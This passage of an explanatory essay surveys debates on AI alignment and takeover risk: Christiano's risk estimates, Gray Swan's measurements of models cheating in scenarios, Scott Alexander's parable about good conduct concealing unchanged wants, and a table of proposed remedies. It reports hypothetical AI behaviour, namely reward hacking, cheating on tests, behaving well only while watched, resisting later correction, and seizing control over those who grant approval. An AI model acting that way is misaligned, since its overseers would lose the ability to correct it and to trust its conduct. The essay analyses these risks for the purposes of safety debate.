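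Those exceptions matter a lot. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that an AI might get its reward and then lose interest in controlling anything. But if it wanted to keep its high score, it would have a reason to stop anyone from correcting it later. As with the agent that wanted 32 paperclips, much depends on whether the AI is disposed to stop when it has enough.

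Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He has no quantitative model behind this, and he puts the chance at roughly even if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can. In September, he had estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). These estimates are one well-informed person's judgement, and they have less support than his argument about scores.

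Gray Swan's results count somewhat against it. If the newest models cheat in only 0.8% or 4.1% of scenarios, developers can evidently train away much of the cheating, or at least the visible part. But the test counts only the cheating it detects, and Christiano expects careful cheating. Even at these rates, an agent with a thousand opportunities to cheat would take about eight of them at the lower rate and 41 at the higher.

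### Could patching be enough?

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker expects developers to solve alignment the way engineers made flying safe. Engineers find faults such as metal fatigue, often before an accident, and fix them one at a time, without a grand theory of why planes crash. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replies with a story in Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell*. Decker falls into hell, where slow-witted demons put him to work and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. The beatings soon make him behave well, but he still wants to leave. The demons then announce that they will make a million copies of him and give the copies great strength.

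The story shows how good conduct can conceal unchanged wants. But Decker has human wants before his training starts, whereas an AI gets its wants from training. The demons' beatings might have worked better on a creature that had no earlier wants. Still, an AI, unlike an aircraft, can behave well just because an inspector is watching, so fixing the faults people notice is less reassuring for AI than for aircraft.

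Some people suggest avoiding the problem by giving an AI no goals beyond carrying out instructions. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, put the case that such an AI would want only to give answers people approved of, so it would have no reason to seek power. By Christiano's argument, it might still seek power, because the surest way to win approval may be to control whoever gives it. MacAskill worried instead that an AI without goals might pick one up unpredictably, because AIs learn from text written by people who have goals. He suggested that it might be safer to supply a mild goal, such as keeping power widely distributed, but called this an empirical question.

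Nobody knows whether present methods will work on a superintelligence. Reed (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks companies' alignment plans might work but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working once AI passes human level. Michael Dickens objected in the discussion of MacAskill and Davidson's essay that if today's methods fail on superintelligence, what companies now write in an AI's constitution won't decide the long-term future.

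Davidson replied that AIs built before superintelligence will influence who controls it and which institutions surround it. Researchers could also later use better methods to aim for the character they had already agreed on. The reply works if people eventually learn to align a superintelligence. Davidson accepts that work on character would be pointless if alignment were completely hopeless.

### Who would have to act

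All these authors think it matters a great deal which goals powerful systems end up serving. They disagree about what determines those goals, and therefore about what people should do.

| Authors | What mainly sets the goals | What they propose |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Davidson | Companies, within limits set by markets and governments | Settle AIs' characters in advance with the people who hold power |
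| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions that no longer need people | Measure human influence over institutions and strengthen it |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Training, in ways nobody can control | Stop the development of superintelligence worldwide |
| Christiano | Training that rewards high scores | Slow down until security, oversight and alignment are ready |

The kind of agreement that MacAskill and Davidson propose would reduce the danger that rivals undercut a well-behaved AI, but it would not help if training failed to produce the AI that everyone had agreed on. Slowing down would ease competition and give researchers more time to improve training, but Christiano told Patel that it could do harm because AI companies' security is weak. Mowshowitz points out that if a company paused after building a dangerous model and somebody stole the model, the company would be in a closer race against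 someone even less able to proceed safely.
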